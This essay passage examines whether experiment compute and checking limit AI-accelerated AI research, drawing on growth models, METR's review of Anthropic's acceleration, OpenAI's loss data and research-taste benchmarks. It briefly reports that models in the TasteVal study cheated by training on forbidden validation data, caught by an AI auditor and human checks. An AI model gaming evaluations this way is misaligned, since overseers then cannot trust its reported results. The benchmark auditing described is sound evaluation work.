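The value of *b* depends largely on experiment compute, the computing power developers use to test ideas. If better thinking can replace experiments, checks should get faster as AI improves. Otherwise, a fixed supply of chips will limit research however clever the researchers are.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it into a growth model:

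d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

*A* is the quality of algorithms, *K* is research compute, *L* is human and AI research labor, and θ sets the pace. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects new progress, λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, and *F* combines compute and labor using σ. With fixed chips, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute well enough that an explosion needs only φ + λ to be above 1.
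- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits *F*, and an explosion requires φ itself to be above 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then cause an explosion.

When σ is below 1, the limit can still be far above today's pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a σ of about 0.83, which caps the speed-up from unlimited thinking at about 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights on compute and labor, the cap would be twofold.

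Such caps assume that companies start with a balanced mix of labor and chips. If a company had today's chips but only one researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than other people, the same formula would limit its progress to about 30 times that researcher's pace. Real companies with the same chips surely do much better. If today's companies also have too few researchers for their chips, the true cap is higher than 30-fold.

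Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what companies buy. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should buy much more compute per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages. Their data covered 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with 2.58% more compute per researcher. On that estimate, thinking is a good substitute for compute.

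Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, this time counting how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could run, because useful experiments may have to grow as leading models do. They found a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace such experiments at all.

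The estimates differ because they use different prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but the price of an experiment at the leading edge rose faster than wages because leading models grew so quickly. Either measure could be right for some kinds of research.

The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of leading-edge experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

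### Replies to the compute bottleneck

Another reply is that better software makes each experiment use less computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and an explosion requires only that φ + λ be above 1.

Efficiency gains allow more experiments only if the experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the best available, they will use the gains to make the test models better, and the number of experiments will stay the same. Eth and Davidson accept that small experiments may become uninformative as the best models improve, but they argue that AI could extrapolate from small experiments, as developers already do with scaling laws. AI could also find more bugs before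 a run starts, stop runs earlier, and concentrate on changes that need no training, such as better instructions for agents.

For Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a crux of the debate is whether important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. The Transformer is a worrying example, because its advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with the formula

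capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* equals *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until the developer gets more chips, however good the algorithms become. In such a world, even a perfect and instant check would not produce an explosion on fixed hardware.

### Later estimates

Some later work suggests that a software-only explosion is close to the borderline or below it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) weighted compute at about two-thirds and labor at one-third in producing research. If the supply of chips is fixed, better software increases only the labor input, which cuts the effective returns to about a third. Even their higher estimate for language models, 1.89, would then fall to about 0.6. This assumes that experiments don't use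 less compute as software improves.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. The central estimates were 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, 49% led to an explosion. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

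It does show what could happen if people kept some of the checking for themselves. When AI can do a share α of research tasks, unlimited AI labor can raise research output to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone. In this formula, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Suppose people always keep 5% of the work, including the final judgment of results. If no task can replace any other (σ = 0), output can rise at most 20-fold. If σ is 0.5, it can rise 400-fold, and at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 about 2,200-fold. Each is a fixed limit on research effort, so growth would eventually slow as ideas got harder to find. An explosion would require the human share to keep shrinking.

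Cunningham and colleagues consider the substitution estimates inconclusive and leave σ out of their calculation. They ask how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests and puts Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. The rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%. They expect the effect to grow as AI improves.

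They also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs. This could produce a spurt of growth that ends when the hard-to-check parts limit the overall pace, as Amdahl's law implies.

### Which parameters decide the outcome

| Parameter | Effect on growth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (*r*ₛ) | Doublings get shorter above 1 and longer below 1 | Many estimates, on both sides of 1 |
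| Shortest possible checking time | Any minimum above zero rules out infinite growth | Ranges from seconds to months, depending on the upgrade |
| How quickly gains shrink (*a*) | Counts three times in the exponent when tests have to confirm each gain | No direct estimate for a self-improving loop |
| How much AI speeds up tests (*b*) | Has to be more than 3*a* for growth faster than exponential | Depends on σ and on the size of useful experiments |
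| Substitution between thinking and compute (σ) | Below 1, fixed chips can cap the speed-up | Estimates from about 0 to 2.58 |
| Share of checking that people keep | A constant share caps research output | Depends partly on what companies and governments choose |

Returns to research and *a* overlap, because smaller gains are one reason each doubling takes more work. A forecaster who started with a historical estimate of *r*ₛ and then subtracted all the work of confirming smaller gains would count part of that work twice. The forecaster should lower the estimate only if the burden of confirming gains grows faster than it did in the past.

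In Tadepalli's model, the most useful input to know is how quickly AI efficiency improves. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. But the model leaves out checking time and experiment compute, so it can't be used to rank their importance. If the shortest useful check takes months, checking time could matter more than any of the model's inputs over the first few years, even with returns well above 1.

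## Whether checking is the slow step in AI development today

If checking were the slow step, AI tools would give researchers many more candidates to test without making models improve much faster. Suppose a company has 100 ideas a month and enough chips to test 100. If AI raises the supply to 1,000 ideas a month and the company gets no more chips, 10,800 untested ideas pile up in a year. Progress then speeds up only to the extent that researchers can guess which 100 ideas are worth testing each month. One would also expect longer queues for tests and review. In 2026 AI companies did have more candidates and at least some longer queues, but the pace of improvement seems to have risen too.

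### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time workers. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

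METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
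| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

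METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to about 1.2 without AI. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

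*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on checking, but outsiders can't examine the evidence for it because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment that longer waits for experiments won't soon stop the acceleration.

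One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. For those experiments, the slow step had been building the candidate. The LM2LM study found that AI-written proposals often do harm, so somebody now has to test all the extra ideas. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

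### What a doubled pace implies about experiments

If METR is right, checking has not stopped AI from speeding up AI development. But checking could still take up most of the time that development still requires. An argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) helps show how. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

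In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Suppose, though, that the figure is right and that the rest of a research project, mainly waiting for experiments, takes as long as before.

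If a 12-fold speed-up of the researchers' own work makes the whole project three times as fast, then by Amdahl's law everything else took 27% of the time before and takes 82% now. Even infinitely fast researchers would then improve algorithms only 3.7 times as fast as before, and the overall pace could rise only from 2 to 2.3 times the old one. In that case, experiments are already the slow step and the acceleration is nearly over, which would resemble Lambert's view that friction will cancel much of the gain from better models.

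Cotra uses a more optimistic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which labor and experiment compute matter equally and more labor always helps:

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

If labor becomes 12 times as productive and compute stays on its old path, research speeds up by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Researchers with more time could, for example, plan each experiment better or learn more from its results.

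| Speed-up of researchers' own work | Overall pace if experiments take a fixed time | Overall pace under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | 2.3 times | No limit |

Both calculations fit METR's estimate about equally well, but they lead to completely different predictions. Cotra adds that the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, so maintaining the faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra estimates that labor had to be 4 to 9 times as productive to double the pace at first, and might now have to be about 10 times as productive to maintain it.

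The doubling weakens some of the more pessimistic estimates from the previous section, such as the twofold cap on the speed-up from unlimited thinking. Algorithms that improve three times as fast would exceed that cap, provided AI labor caused most of the change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the finding rules out strong versions of the compute bottleneck, because labor sped up and compute growth did not. But Davidson thinks a shortage of experiments could slow progress a bit later, and that this was always the most plausible kind of bottleneck. Progress could also slow if the best new algorithms only work at larger scales.

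### OpenAI's prediction errors

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is a natural place to look for a checking bottleneck, because confirming an improvement there can take many expensive runs. It also has an unusually precise measure of progress in pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, the prediction error discussed earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use it to compare models and agree on safety standards.

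*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the errors of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. In this fit, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Such a sudden acceleration would be surprising if expensive tests were holding back pretraining research.

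However, AI may have had little to do with it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an online comment, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI then had plenty of unused computing power to apply to the improved methods. This fits the sudden change of slope, and gw thinks any other explanation has to fit the evidence better.

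If gw is right, improvements that wait for a successful large training run will arrive together, so a long backlog can look like an explosion of progress when it is released. gw also puts the gap between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 at five or six months, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. Each new generation of full-size model therefore still seems to take several months, however quickly researchers come up with ideas.

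The data have weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI splits text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and that the figures may not correct for this. The sample of unseen code was also small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.

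Prediction error also leaves out a large part of what makes a model useful. It barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models became far more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same error but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a developer who checked only prediction error would have missed it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published the company's own curve, in which the error likewise falls over time.

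The trend in OpenAI's prediction errors also has a break that does not appear in two broad capability indexes. METR researchers hypothesized in December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A single new technique can make AI progress accelerate. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that began when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and used reinforcement learning more heavily. That acceleration appeared in other measures but not in a test that gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. So faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research or that checks have become easier.

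### Where checking holds people up

Code review is the clearest case of checking becoming a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it, while the engineer gave directions and reviewed the results. An engineer who once spent one hour a day reviewing code would need a full eight-hour day to review eight times as much with the same care. A company in this position has to review less carefully, hire more reviewers or hand some of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer, but it misses many bugs.

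Checking would take less work if the AI wrote better code. Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering tasks has risen to 76%, according to BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?*. The other 24% still fail, and someone has to find out which ones they are.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that it still implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That assumption is questionable because Patel and colleagues found that agents have more trouble building on agent-written code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

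Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure rates each task by how long it takes a person. In the original data, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. If that continues, timing people on tasks at the limit of AI's ability will take eight times as many working hours each year as the year before. METR estimates that some tasks in its latest set would take people far longer than any in the original set.

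A computer can run a finished test very quickly, but AI can't yet take over designing such tests, so people still have to decide what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even experts with internal data have trouble measuring the overall pace. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early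 warning threshold. The best models also already score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so further gains are small and hard to tell from noise.

### Getting more from each experiment

AI could ease the shortage of experiments by choosing better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability separately from programming skill. The model being tested describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does all the programming. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. Each attempt can use one chip for up to 40 hours of computation. The team recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts had the same coding agent and limits, but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret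 results.

The main score compares how much computation a model and an expert need to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the 20 models tested, averaging 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needs about 17 hours to match what an expert achieves in 40. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts.

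Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Such savings could make up for some of the shrinkage in gains. Halving a gain quadruples the computation needed to confirm it, so a 2.3-fold saving would offset a fall of about one-third in the size of gains (√2.3 is about 1.5). Four more doublings in a year would give a 16-fold saving and offset a fall of three-quarters.

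That comparison is too favorable to AI, because choosing experiments well doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. An AI might need only a few experiments to find a change worth 0.1 points and then need as many runs as anyone else to confirm it. The best models' speed is also improving much more quickly than the quality of their final results. Judged on final results alone, regardless of the computation used, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The efficiency score doesn't count any improvement a model makes after it has passed the expert's best result.

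Some of the checking in the study still took human effort. The team spent an average of about 30 hours designing and building each task. An AI auditor looked for cheating after every run, and people confirmed each case it flagged. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which every task forbids. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or two other leading models.

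Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's probability that improvements in research judgment alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the eight tasks represent research at leading companies. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to verify, so the tasks leave out much of what makes checking difficult.

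### Work without clear answers

Skeptics can accept nearly all of these gains and still doubt that AI will speed up the rest of the research process. METR's estimate and the TasteVal result both apply to well-specified tasks that a computer can score soon after the AI finishes. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models have unsurprisingly improved fastest on them. Researchers also have to decide which question to study, when to abandon an approach and whether a benchmark still measures anything that users need.

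AI does noticeably worse on such decisions. In the study Salvaggio describes, for example, the agents stuck with approaches that were obviously failing. In METR's latest evaluations, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks, and thought researchers need to do much more work to understand why.

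*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between research proposals, a decision that comes before any experiment. Models picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety, and the answer key was the preferences of experienced researchers. To make the key reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements, and the team kept only the preferences the researchers felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimates that other human researchers would agree with it on about 77%.

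Suppose a company has to make 100 choices like these, and each wrong one wastes a month of research. If the key is right, relying on the model would waste 40 months, compared with 23 for a human researcher. The model could still be useful for sorting through a long list of ideas that nobody has time to read, though the company would do better to let people make the final choice. But the experts behind the key could be wrong too. Checking their answers would require carrying out both projects in each pair and comparing the results, which could take months or years.
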